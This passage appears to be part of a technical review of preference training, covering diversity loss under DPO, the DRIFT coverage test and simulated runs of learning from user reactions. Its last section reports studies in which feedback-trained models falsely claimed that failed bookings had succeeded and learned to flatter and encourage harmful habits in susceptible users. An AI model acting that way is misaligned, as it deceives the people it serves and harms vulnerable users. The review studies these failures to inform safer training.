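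Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, point out that once the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is wide enough, nothing in DPO's loss pushes the chosen answer's probability back up. They show that the loss splits into one part that uses the preferences and another that keeps the policy near the reference model, and that DPO applies the second part only to the labelled answers. Their method, PRO, extends it to all other answers by treating them as a single answer, whose probability is whatever the labelled ones leave over. This penalizes the policy for lowering the probability of both labelled answers.

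PRO also works with single answers marked good or bad. Guo and colleagues report that it did about as well with one good answer for every 100 bad ones as with equal numbers. Conversation logs contain between two and 17 times as many complaints as praise, so PRO could in principle use both without someone having to create a chosen answer for each complaint. Nobody has yet compared it with DRIFT on the same complaints.

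## Response diversity: why preference training reduces it and what has been measured

Training updates that never fade can still narrow a model's answers, because the policy that DPO aims for is itself narrow.

### How a small majority becomes near certainty

Suppose 60% of people want the landlord's email summarised in bullet points (answer A), 40% want a short paragraph (answer B), and the reference model writes each half the time. A model that matched these tastes would write bullet points six times out of ten. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that RLHF and DPO aim for something far more lopsided:

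π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p(y)^(1/β)

Here p(y) is the share of people who prefer y to the alternative. If β is 0.1, the formula raises each share to the tenth power. The odds of A over B rise from 1.5:1 to about 58:1 (1.5¹⁰), so the paragraph appears in fewer than 2% of summaries.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference for one response over another means a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the preferred response by e^(gap/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, a 60% preference multiplies the odds by about 58, and an 80% preference multiplies them by about a million.

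Training only has to change the model slightly to produce these odds, which correspond to an implicit reward margin, s, of 0.405. If both answers are 200 tokens long, s reaches 0.405 when each token becomes about 1% more likely in A and about 1% less likely in B.

Exaggerating the majority's preference is sometimes useful. If the 40% had misread the question, a model that always sided with the 60% would be right. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this and note that much of the 37% disagreement among raters in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used, may be random error.

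They blame the exaggeration on the Kullback–Leibler penalty, which seems odd because Rafailov and colleagues credit the same penalty with keeping answers varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to narrow answers comes from maximising the average reward, and that the penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports this view, because without any penalty the best policy would write A every time. But β controls both variety and closeness to the reference model, so a developer who raises it to protect variety also keeps the policy closer to the model that training is supposed to improve on.

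Slocum and colleagues' remedy is to separate the two. The penalty consists of a cross-entropy term, which keeps the policy to answers that the reference model finds likely, and an entropy term, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy term its own weight, α:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) p(y)^(1/α)

If α equals β, this is ordinary DPO. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the odds in the example from 58:1 to about 7.6:1. At α = 1, the odds are back to 1.5:1, which matches people's tastes.

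Developers can also get more varied answers from a finished model by raising its sampling temperature, which flattens the probability distribution over each next token. This soon produces non-words, because every token is another chance for an error. SPL instead flattens the distribution over whole answers. In Slocum and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B-Instruct, SPL gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than a higher temperature did, on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three variety measures. On hard school maths problems with 128 attempts each, SPL did 10% better than ordinary DPO. DPO was better on easy and medium problems, where the most likely answer is usually right. Very high values of α also lowered quality in chat.

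### What a log of complaints does to the calculation

The share p(y) comes from people comparing two answers, and a log made only of complaints has no such comparisons. The log shows how often users objected to each kind of answer, which depends partly on how often the chatbot gave that kind of answer and on how readily the people who disliked it complain.

The table uses Pan and colleagues' formula for DPO's end point, π_ref(y|x) (p⁺/p⁻)^(1/β), to show how much this matters. The shares of the rejected answers (p⁻) and the chosen answers (p⁺) are invented, and β is 0.1. The model in training writes the chosen answers, as in DRIFT with the complaint hidden. Every user who gets the less-liked style complains, except where the table notes otherwise.

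| Situation | Rejected answers (A, B) | Chosen answers (A, B) | Final odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users prefer A, and the logged chatbot wrote both equally often | 40%, 60% | 50%, 50% | 58 to 1 |
| 60% prefer A, but the logged chatbot wrote A four times as often as B | 73%, 27% | 50%, 50% | 1 to 18,000 |
| 60% prefer A, but people who prefer B complain three times as readily | 67%, 33% | 50%, 50% | 1 to 1,000 |
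| Users are evenly split, but the model in training already writes A 60% of the time | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% | 86 to 1 |

If users see each style equally often and are equally ready to complain, their complaints reproduce the majority result exactly. But if the old chatbot nearly always wrote bullet points, most complaints about style will be about bullet points, and training will push the model towards paragraphs, which most users like less. A developer could correct for this by dividing the number of complaints about each style by the number of times the chatbot used it, since the full log contains both figures. Correcting for differences in how readily people complain is much harder, because the log doesn't show how users who didn't complain felt.

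In the last row, users have no shared preference. The model writes A slightly more often, so A appears more often among the chosen answers, and training makes the model write A even more often. The narrowed model then writes the chosen answers for DRIFT's next round. DRIFT's single pass per round may stop well short of these extremes, but the formula gives no reason to expect it to preserve variety.

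### Learning only from mistakes

Experiments on maths problems give some reason to hope that training on complaints may not narrow a model's responses. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had two Qwen models answer each of 7,500 maths problems eight times, and checked the answers automatically. They trained one copy of each model only to make its correct answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely.

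They then counted the test problems that a model solved at least once in k attempts. After training on its correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems with a single attempt, but fewer than before training when given more than eight. A copy trained only on its mistakes did about as well with a single attempt, and matched or beat the untrained model at 256 attempts. Its entropy stayed close to the untrained model's, while the entropy of the copy trained on correct answers fell quickly.

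Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by analyzing the gradient. Raising the probability of one correct answer lowers the probability of every other answer, including other correct ones. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer redistributes that probability among the other answers according to how likely each already was.

This sounds like the squeezing effect, in which most of the probability a rejected answer loses goes to the likeliest answer, but the mistakes here came from the models being trained. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, it appears often among the mistakes, and training makes it less likely. Once all of the model's answers to a problem are correct, that problem has no further effect on training. DRIFT's rejected answers are a fixed set from ChatGPT, so neither safeguard applies. Zhu and colleagues' results are more relevant to a company whose users complain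 about its current model.

*EAPO* (2026) reports the same pattern of entropy in open-ended question answering, but other later studies qualify the finding. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that training on mistakes alone only matches a standard method at 32 attempts, on a model much like Zhu and colleagues', and that leaving out either correct or incorrect answers harms reasoning. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training on mistakes kept entropy higher on logic tasks, but accuracy was worse. High entropy is therefore a poor measure of useful variety, since random guessing also produces it.

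### Which training stage loses the most variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one model family, Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. They compared three versions with 7 billion parameters:

- **Think** learned by imitation from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two teacher models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
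- **Instruct** started from Think's first checkpoint, learned from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then went through the same two later stages.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model (the model before any of this training) to reinforcement learning.

Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code and stories. A separate model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The measure of variety was the average distance between embeddings. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

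| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO had little effect on the variety of Think's responses, most of which had already been lost. Instruct had 62% of its variety left before DPO and 39% after, so DPO removed more than a third of what remained. Training on broader examples can also restore lost variety, and in Instruct it recovered a median of 40% of what the starting checkpoint had lost.

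The DPO results are relevant to DRIFT because Olmo's developers used Geng and colleagues' recipe, which pairs a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's, and DRIFT's pairs are similar. Instruct's data also included pairs judged by GPT, so its 23-point drop can't be attributed to the recipe alone. DRIFT also starts from instruction-tuned models, which may have little variety left to lose, as was true of Think.

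Karouzos and colleagues also found that varied wording can hide a loss of variety in content. On a story-writing task, Think's answers used a much wider range of word sequences than the base model's (0.80 against 0.23 on their scale), but varied less in meaning (0.20 against 0.54). A judging model still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, more than 80% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions and about 60% in mathematics. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% remained, so most of the loss there came from models giving fewer wrong answers. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but some of that variety may also have been mistakes, because its variants solved only 50 to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and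 80% for Instruct.

The study covers one model family, and its versions differ in more than their training data, so it can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the training method. It does show that the loss of diversity attributed to DPO depends heavily on what the model learned beforehand.

### A model that ranks well and repeats one word

Developers often check preference training by measuring how often the model gives the better of two unseen answers a higher probability. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) show in *ECHO* that this test can be badly misleading. They trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 driving situations, each with four responses ranked by how serious the consequences would be. On 600 unseen lists, the model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time. But when it wrote its own answers, it nearly always repeated the fragment "textt". Fourteen of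 the 17 base models they tested failed in a similar way, repeating either a single token or forms of one word, such as "crash".

The failure comes from a shift in the model's internal state that is nearly the same for good and bad answers. A ranking loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a change that moves both by nearly the same amount hardly affects it. In four of the failed models, the shift lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both answers, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average. The shift also raises one token's score at every position, and once that score exceeds those of the words the model would normally choose, the model keeps producing that token instead.

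Li and colleagues tested this explanation. When they added the shift to an untrained model, it began repeating the same token, but random shifts of the same size did not cause this repetition. When they removed half of the shift's effect on word choice from a failed model, the share of broken answers on 60 prompts fell from 100% to zero.

The risk depends on how large the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers must be before a loss stops widening it. The table compares three losses on UltraFeedback pairs with Llama-2-7B. SimPO and the ranking loss both score an answer by its average log-probability per token, but SimPO stops widening the gap at a much smaller size.

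| Loss and length of training | Gap per token at which pushing nearly stops | Broken answers | Preferred to the starting model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, usual length | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, all parameters, three times the usual length | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| Ordinary DPO (β = 0.1), three times the usual length | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

DRIFT uses ordinary DPO with the same β, so this kind of breakdown is unlikely, and its WildBench scores rule it out for the published runs. However, Li and colleagues kept the same reference model throughout. If DRIFT renews its reference each round, the loss can train the model to open a new gap each time, and nobody has measured how the shift grows over several rounds.

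Across 17 of the UltraFeedback runs, models that ranked unseen answers more accurately tended to write answers that an outside reward model scored lower (a rank correlation of −0.78). The runs used different losses, so this doesn't show that better ranking always harms writing. But given this result, DRIFT's published training curves, which show a widening gap between chosen and rejected answers, are not evidence about variety.

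### Training on varied human answers

Some kinds of training need not narrow a model's responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with the people they are meant to imitate. It divides the probability that two independent model answers to the same question match by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied. In the bullet-point example, two people agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) and two answers from the fully trained DPO policy match about 97% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.9.

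They tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys, asking each to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. They then trained all four to imitate real respondents' answers. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes made the ratio worse. One model's ratio on a US survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. A second experiment used programs written by people. Before training, two of the models were more varied than the programmers and two were less varied. Training moved all four towards the human level.

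A theorem explains why this works. If C is the probability that two answers match, p the human distribution and q the model's, then

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Imitation training reduces the divergence on the right, so with enough data the model's variety has to approach the human level.

The result applies only to training by imitation. Skobelev and colleagues note that adding more data does not remove the narrowing built into preference objectives. Their method also needs a good sample of the answers a model should give, whereas a complaint log mostly contains answers it should avoid. Training on the few answers that satisfied users would teach the model to match the variety of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers as well as their quality.

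### DRIFT's test of coverage

Wang and colleagues claim that DRIFT preserves a model's capacity to explore different good answers. They tested this on 50 prompts, separately for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models:

1. They sampled 128 answers to each prompt from each of three trained models, one trained with SPIN, one with IterDPO and one with DRIFT.
2. The model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B turned every answer into an embedding.
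3. A program called UMAP reduced the embeddings to points on a two-dimensional map, placing similar answers near one another.
4. They laid a grid over the map and computed a density at each grid point g. Each answer adds a small smooth hill around its position, and answers with higher rewards count for more. The combined surface for all three models is Z_all(g).
5. The fifth of the grid points with the highest values became the "global high-reward region", H. The lowest value in that fifth is the threshold, z_high.
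6. They built a similar surface, D_m(g), from the answers of each method m alone, and counted how much of H it covered:

Share(m) = |{g in H : D_m(g) ≥ z_high}| / |H|

Averaged over the 50 prompts, DRIFT covered the largest share at both sizes, and its lead was wider at 14B. With a large sample of 128 answers per prompt, this is evidence that DRIFT's answers were more spread out than the other methods', but the measure has several weaknesses.

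A point can fall in the region H because it is near many mediocre answers rather than a few good ones. Ten answers with a reward of 0.5 in one place add as much to the surface as five with a reward of 1. H also always covers a fifth of the grid, even if every answer to a prompt is poor.

Rewards also affect the comparison between methods. If the separate surfaces weight answers by reward, as the combined one does, a model with better answers can cross the threshold at more points without giving more varied answers. DRIFT had the highest benchmark scores of the three, so some of its lead could come from quality. The size of that share depends on the model that scored the answers, which Wang and colleagues don't name in their description of the test. A scorer that gave higher rewards to long, neatly formatted answers would favour DRIFT, whose 14B model wrote answers on WildBench about 1.6 times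 as long as SPIN's after two rounds.

The map adds its own distortion. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve distances or areas, so a region twice as large on the map doesn't necessarily contain twice as many kinds of answer. The layout can also change with UMAP's settings and random starting point. Measuring distances between the original embeddings, as Karouzos and colleagues did, would avoid these problems.

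Some of the variety may be in layout. In the carnivorous-plants example, DRIFT's responses covered a part of the map that the other models' didn't, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its use of Markdown, a simple code for headings and bold type. The prompt allowed other plants, but the sample papers from all three models cover Venus flytraps, pitcher plants and sundews, in the order the prompt lists them. A different layout can help a reader, but it is a weaker kind of variety than a different choice of plants or a different argument.

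The most serious gap is that the comparison includes only the three trained models and not the untrained Qwen2.5, so it can't show whether DRIFT preserved, increased or reduced variety. Suppose the untrained model covered 60% of the region, DRIFT 45%, IterDPO 30% and SPIN 25%. DRIFT would have the widest coverage of the three methods but would still have lost a quarter of the untrained model's coverage. IterDPO and SPIN are also weak baselines, since training with either often made the model worse.

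So the test supports the claim that DRIFT narrows responses less than SPIN and IterDPO do, but not the claim that it "preserves" exploratory capacity.

Researchers could make the missing comparison with little compute. They could sample the same number of answers from the untrained model, the warm-start model and each round of DRIFT, and discard any answer below a fixed standard of quality. They could then compare the average distance between the embeddings of the remaining answers, with length and formatting held roughly equal. Including the version of DRIFT trained on UltraFeedback would show whether training on complaints affects variety. The instructions in Wang and colleagues' published code cover the training data and the two benchmarks but not the coverage test, so other teams would have to rebuild that test.

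### Methods that train for variety

Some methods make variety part of the training goal. SPL would be the easiest to combine with training on complaints, because it changes only the loss and could use DRIFT's pairs as they are. It would also reduce the errors that come from counting complaints. In the row of the invented table where the old chatbot mostly wrote bullet points, setting α to 1 would reduce the odds in favour of paragraphs from 18,000 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. The model would still favour paragraphs, but it would no longer almost entirely drop the bullet points that most users prefer.

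*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are chosen. Its method, DivPO, samples many answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The chosen answer is the most unusual of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected answer is the most typical of the low-scoring ones. DivPO can measure how unusual an answer is using the model's own probability for it, the frequency of its words, or a language model's assessment.

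When asked to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named more than 10% of them Astrid. Online DPO keeps sampling new answers from the current model during training. DivPO made the invented details up to 45.6% more diverse than online DPO did, with answers of similar or better quality. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that ordinary DPO reduced variety more online than with a fixed set of answers, because a narrowing model produces narrower training data. DRIFT carries a similar risk of narrowing its own training data.

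DivPO can't use a complaint log directly, because it needs a pool of answers for each prompt and the log usually contains only one failed answer. But it would fit into DRIFT's third step. For each complaint, the current model could write 16 answers instead of one. A judging model would discard those with the fault the user had pointed out, and the most unusual remaining answer would become the chosen one. The logged answer would still be the rejected one. For the tenant, that might mean choosing three bullet points arranged by deadline over the model's usual three. This would require generating 16 times as many answers, plus a judge, which DRIFT was designed to do without. The judge would also need a strict standard, since the most unusual answer in a pool is often unusual because something is wrong with it.

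In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a method for agents, DDO, that sets a target for how often a model should use each successful approach. They start from a recording of a successful session, return to a point in the middle, and have a stronger model try other actions from there. Each attempt runs to the end and counts as a success or a failure.

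Training then treats the two kinds of comparison differently. Between a success and a failure, it uses the ordinary DPO loss. Between two successes, it aims for fixed odds:

q(j) ∝ q_ref(j)^α

Here q_ref(j) is the reference model's share for successful branch j, and α (a different setting from SPL's α) is 0.5 by default. At that default, if the reference model takes route A four times as often as route B, the target odds are 2 to 1. Once the policy reaches those odds, the comparison stops changing them. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap if given a pair that marks one route as the winner.

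Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of game-like tasks and on a simulated online shop. Models trained with DDO solved more tasks than those trained with DPO or two adaptations of DivPO, and found more distinct ways of solving them. They also recovered best when the researchers replaced one of their actions with another, a practical benefit of having more than one way to solve a task.

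DDO could use a complaint only as a failure label. It also needs at least two successes from the same starting point, and even the 491 conversations in which a user accepted a revised answer normally provide only one each. A judging model could supply more by approving several new answers to the same prompt. Setting α to 1 would then keep those answers at the reference model's odds while the complaint made the failed answer less likely. This would address narrowing more directly than anything in DRIFT, but nobody has tried it, SPL or DivPO on real complaints. Coding agents may be the best place to start, because a developer can often restore the files to their state before the failed action and run automatic tests on each alternative.

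## Long simulated runs of learning from user reactions

DRIFT's longest run had five rounds. A model that learned from its users every night would pass that number within a week, and each night's training would build on what it had already learned, including its mistakes. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran such a loop 127 times with simulated users, for up to a simulated year, to see how it develops.

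### Nightly training in a simulated shop

The models were Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, where a user's reactions would never have to leave the device. Most runs used the smaller model in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model received requests such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and could search, browse and buy. WebShop scores each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request. A simulated day went as follows:

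1. The model works through 30 requests, and a simulated user reacts to each result.
2. A judge decides which attempts were good, and these become lessons.
3. After a rejected attempt, the model tries once more with a hint. If the judge accepts the retry, it becomes a lesson and also forms a preference pair, with the failed attempt as the rejected half.
4. At night, the model trains to imitate the new lessons and some recent ones, and trains with DPO on the pairs. Only a small add-on to the model changes.
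5. In the morning, the model takes an exam of 50 requests that it never trains on, marked out of 100.

Kongsilp compared several judges:

- **True outcome.** This judge accepts any attempt that WebShop scores at 0.5 or more. No deployed system has such a judge, so it serves as an upper bound. It allows no retries, so these runs have no DPO.
- **Stated verdict.** A fixed rule knows which kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give and accepts only praise. It represents a reader that never misreads anyone.
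- **The model itself.** The model reviews its own attempt, with or without the user's words.
- **A separate reader.** A second copy of Qwen3-0.6B, trained beforehand to interpret reactions and then frozen, sees the request and the user's reaction but not what the model did. If it finds the reaction unclear, the model learns nothing from it.

In the first two experiments, the simulated user either said nothing or replied with a fixed sentence that matched the outcome. In the next two, the user had a personality and could also settle for a poor result, move on without comment or give up politely. The table shows average exam scores after 14 days. Nearly all are averages of five runs. The untrained model scored about 13.

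| Judge | Experiment 1, plain user | Experiment 2, plain user | Experiment 3, lifelike user | Experiment 4, lifelike user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63 | 62 | 62 | 63 |
| Stated verdict | 42 | – | – | – |
| Model, without the user's words | 27 | – | – | – |
| Model, with the user's words | 23 | 16 | 15 | 19 |
| Separate reader | – | 40 (version 1) | 23 (version 2) | 45 (version 3) |
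| No learning | 14 | – | – | – |

### Self-judging rose and then decayed

When the model judged itself without the user's words, it averaged 55 after a week, not far behind the runs with the true outcome, but that had halved a week later. Scores also declined when the model was given the user's words. Kongsilp continued five such runs for a year. Their average score peaked at about 52 on day 6, was back at its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three runs at zero. A single run with the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week onwards. Kongsilp also tried four designs for the add-on, some of them meant to protect earlier learning, and the scores fell with all four.

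These scores mostly measure one simple skill, finishing a purchase. The untrained model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks. After 14 days of training on the true outcome, it did so in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, it bought something in 4%. A subtler skill might be harder both to learn from so few lessons and to lose.

Other forms of self-judging have produced a similar rise and fall. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model when its answer agreed with the majority of its own answers. Accuracy peaked and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained this way gave the final answer "0" to two unrelated science questions, although its reasoning had reached the correct answer to both. It still earned the full reward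 because all its attempts agreed. But *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that another self-made reward, called self-certainty, stayed stable, though it improved the model very little.

The cause of the decay in Kongsilp's runs is less clear. Between 17% and 47% of the lessons in the self-judged runs were failures, but this share only weakly separates the runs that ended well from those that ended badly. DPO is another possible cause. Each night's training uses that morning's model as the reference, so nothing keeps the model close to its starting point over many nights, and the runs with the true outcome didn't use DPO. Kongsilp acknowledges that the retries and the DPO training may explain part of the gap between judges. A run with the true outcome and retries would help settle this.

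### Polite reactions to failure

Version 1 of the reader learned from the satisfaction labels in the WildReward data. With the plain user, it accepted at most seven lessons per run in 14 days, compared with about 260 for the true outcome. Four of its five runs still finished between 34 and 59, so a few good lessons were enough to teach the model to buy. But when a user warmly thanked the model for a failed attempt, this reader treated the thanks as full praise. For version 2, Kongsilp used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to label reactions from six public datasets and write extra examples of difficult kinds, such as sarcasm and polite unhappiness.

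Version 2 was then run five times with the lifelike user. Two runs reached 55 and 57, while the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of those three, the reader had scored one to three conversations as successes when the user had politely given up. For instance, the user who wanted loafers got nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this the top score, with a confidence of 0.92.

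A rough calculation shows why this was likely to happen. At the start, the model buys nothing in about 80% of attempts, and the simulated user gives up after half of those, or about 12 times on the first day. Version 2 misread 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints in a later test, so about two of the 12 would become lessons. Nearly all such lessons would teach the model to end an attempt without buying. As the model buys less, it receives more give-ups and less real praise, which compounds the error.

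Version 3 first checks whether the reaction clearly judges the result, and scores it only if it does. It misread 1.0% of the same give-ups and polite complaints. But it also recognised fewer real approvals, 59% of plain acceptances compared with 70% for version 2. By the same rough calculation, a run with version 3 has about a one in nine chance of a bad lesson on the first night. One of the five runs accepted a give-up that night, and that run fell to zero. The other four were between 53 and 60 on day 14.

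The 1.0% is probably too optimistic for real users. Kongsilp built version 3 after seeing version 2 fail, its labelling guide contains an example almost identical to the message about the loafers, and the test used reactions from the same simulated user. A larger reader might not do much better, since Qwen3-32B classified as approval about half of the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions it wrote itself.

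The best-supported finding on WebShop is that early mistakes hurt the final score. Of the 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. Kongsilp also reports that, across 97 runs of 14 days, final scores were lower when failures made up a larger share of the lessons (a rank correlation of −0.81). That figure is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The runs with the true outcome also strengthen the correlation, because they had no failed lessons and always scored about 62. Without them, it is −0.61.

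### Good lessons that faded

Kongsilp extended the runs with version 3 to 60 days. The scores of the four runs that had survived the first night fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and to between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the level of self-judging. With the true outcome, the score stayed at 62. Yet at most 10% of the lessons in those four runs were failures.

Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded. Lessons were scarce, at about two a day compared with 20 for the true outcome, because the reader approved only 10 to 13% of the model's good attempts. The runs with version 1 had even fewer lessons and kept their gains, so Kongsilp doubts that scarcity alone explains the decline. But those runs lasted only two weeks, and version 3 also kept its gains for that long.

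Repetition is another possibility. The nightly training set holds about 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 new lessons a day, each one leaves the set after two or three nights, but at two a day it stays for about three weeks, so the model trains on the same few purchases repeatedly. DPO could have contributed too. Kongsilp proposes limiting a run with the true outcome to two lessons a day, which would show whether scarce lessons fade even when they are all correct and DPO isn't used.

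### Outcomes the user cannot see

WebShop's simulated users always knew whether they had received the right product. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the model changes bookings, orders or phone plans in a database that the customer never sees. The model served 30 airline and retail customers a day for 30 days, all played by Gemini 3 Flash. Its tests also covered telecom, although it served no telecom customers during those 30 days. The model had no retries, so DPO was not used.

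Version 3 of the reader interpreted these customers' reactions accurately, but the customers were often wrong about whether the model had completed their task. One asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The reader gave the conversation the top score. Of the conversations the reader accepted, 80% were failures. The table shows the percentage of exam tasks completed on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three runs.

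| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Lessons a day | Lessons that were real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 | 5.3 | 100% |
| 1.7B, reader | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 | 2.6 | 20% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 | 5.2 | 100% |
| 0.6B, reader | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 | 2.4 | 20% |

The larger model completed 23% of all exam tasks before it learned from customers' reactions and 4% afterward. The smaller model lost much less and ended slightly ahead of the runs that used the true outcome. With only three runs per row, the clearest difference between the judges is in the larger model's airline score.

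Interpreting the customer's words more accurately can't solve this problem, because they contain nothing about an error the customer hasn't noticed. Training only on complaints, as DRIFT mostly does, avoids rewarding such errors, since a customer who thanks the model isn't complaining, but it doesn't correct the errors either.

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping advisers from Llama-3-8B with DPO. One learned from ratings that a simulated shopper gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the shopper had seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. They tested both advisers on 200 real people.

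| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product fitted | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked both advisers equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have revealed which one was misleading them. Participants followed set shopping tasks, so regret rates may differ when people spend their own money. The method also needs a believable outcome to show. An airline could check its own database before treating a customer's thanks as a success.

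### Correct lessons, mostly from one domain

Every lesson from the true outcome was correct, yet the larger model's overall exam score fell from 23% to 13%. The model succeeded more often with airline customers, so about 72% of its lessons came from airline conversations, even though retail had more than twice as many training tasks. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its telecom score fell from 32% to 10%. Kongsilp suggests that learning from successes may narrow a model towards what it already does well.

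The fall in telecom is stronger evidence than the rise in airline. Telecom fell in all six runs with the true outcome, and by more than 10 points in four of them. The rise in airline is between one and two of the 20 exam tasks, which is within the noise. Kongsilp ran no version with balanced lessons, so the imbalance may not be the cause, and any training on airline and retail might have weakened telecom. The model may also have learned to refuse more often, which is right in some of the airline tasks, but many telecom tasks need the model to act.

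This narrowing is in the range of tasks a model can do. A loss of variety in the good answers to one prompt is a different kind of narrowing, and none of the 127 runs measured how varied the model's successful answers were. But the imbalance could easily arise in a real product, where satisfied reactions would come mostly from the tasks the model already handles well. Kongsilp recommends balancing the repeated lessons across skills, but hasn't tested it.

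### Targeting the users who reward bad behaviour

In Kongsilp's runs, the model learned from failures that users had been too polite or too poorly informed to criticise. Earlier simulations show that a model can also learn to elicit misleading approval from users. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over many rounds with KTO. In each round, a simulated user rated the current model's conversations. The top-rated sixteenth became the good examples, and the lowest-rated sixteenth became the bad ones.

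They built four settings in which an honest answer could earn a lower rating:

- **Therapy.** The user wants encouragement for a harmful habit.
- **Booking.** The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error.
- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and if they do, it feels good at first.
- **Politics.** The user wants agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In the booking setting, for example, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

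In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits, the model learned to encourage those users and to treat the others properly. It identified the 2% from a profile in the prompt that described them as easily persuaded. In a further test with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to tell the users apart by that.

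Average scores are a poor safeguard against this. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting it led the model to talk users out of making bookings instead of lying about them.

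The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because they were instructed to, so the study can't show how many real users would. It does show that a small number can be enough for a model to learn to give such answers. The best-known case with real users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered them.

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO instead of KTO. Half of the users were susceptible. The harmful targeting appeared again. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in therapy (a rank correlation with model size of −0.84) but more in advice (0.81) and politics (0.72).

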